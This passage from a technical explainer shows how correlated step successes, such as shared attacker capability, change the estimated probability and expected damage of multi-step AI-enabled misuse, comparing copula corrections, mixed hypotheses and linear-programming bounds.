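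In the five-step example, the inputs are marginal probabilities and the named cause is capability. Suppose the analyst thinks the chance of high capability is between 5% and 20%, and the chance of success at each step in that state is between 0.6 and 0.9. If every marginal probability stays at 20%, the probability that all five steps succeed ranges from 0.0041 to 0.12. The original values give 0.033. At 100 attempts a year and $10 million of damage per success, the expected damage is $4.1 million to $118 million a year, compared with $320,000 if the marginal probabilities are simply multiplied together.

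Although this range is wide, even its lower end is 13 times the plain product. Better evidence about either parameter would narrow the range, which makes those parameters the next thing to investigate. The range covers only uncertainty about capability, so the analyst should widen it if attacker skill or another remaining cause could link the steps.

### Whether a poor correction is worse than none

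SaferAI's modelers left out copulas partly because they feared that bad estimates of correlation would do more harm than good. Bhardwaj and colleagues support this concern by proving that if an analyst fits the wrong dependence model, collecting more data can narrow the confidence interval around the wrong answer until it almost never contains the right one. In their example, three components each succeed 60% of the time. A Gaussian copula gives a 39% chance that all three succeed, but another dependence pattern with the same success rates for each component and each pair gives 33%.

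For a chain of agents that are supposed to succeed, positive dependence makes the plain product of their success probabilities too low, so the estimate errs on the side of caution. In a misuse scenario, success means harm, so leaving out the correction for dependence understates the risk.

Whether a rough correction improves the estimate depends on how strongly the steps are linked. If the hidden-capability example is correct, the plain product is 103 times too low, while assuming complete dependence gives 0.2, which is only six times too high. Entering the wrong kind of correlation in the copula gives 0.0059, less than six times too low. But if the steps are independent, the two-level correction is 103 times too high.

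An analyst who doesn't know which is true can average the two. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the steps are independent and a 10% chance that they depend on capability as in the example:

0.9 × 0.00032 + 0.1 × 0.0328 = 0.0036

This is 11 times the plain product, even though the analyst thinks the steps are probably independent. A modest chance of strong dependence can account for most of the expected harm.

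The objection is much stronger when the direction of the dependence is in doubt. In the earlier alarm example without a shared cause, the correct total is 0.00002, and any of the corrections in the first table would move the estimate further from the truth. An analyst who can't tell whether shared capability or the defenders' response matters more should report a range that extends both below and above the plain product.

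With enough test data, an analyst doesn't have to assume a pattern of dependence. Bhardwaj and colleagues measure how often groups of stages succeed together, then use linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find the lowest chance of complete success consistent with those measurements. On real data from a four-stage task, this minimum was 25% using the success rates for single stages and pairs, and rose to 41% when the rates for groups of three were added.

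The same method gives these limits for the five-step example, assuming that the analyst knows each success rate exactly:

| Success rates that the analyst knows | Possible chance that all five succeed |
|---|---|
| Single steps | 0 to 0.2 |
| Single steps and pairs | 0 to 0.08 |
| Single steps, pairs and groups of three | 0 to 0.053 |
| Single steps and groups of two, three and four | 0.029 to 0.041 |

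Data on how often pairs of steps succeed together lower the upper limit considerably but can't rule out an overall probability of zero. The range becomes narrow only when the analyst knows how often four steps succeed together, and by then testing all five would take little extra work. The limits apply only to the attackers, models and targets tested, so the analyst would need new measurements after a jump in AI capability.
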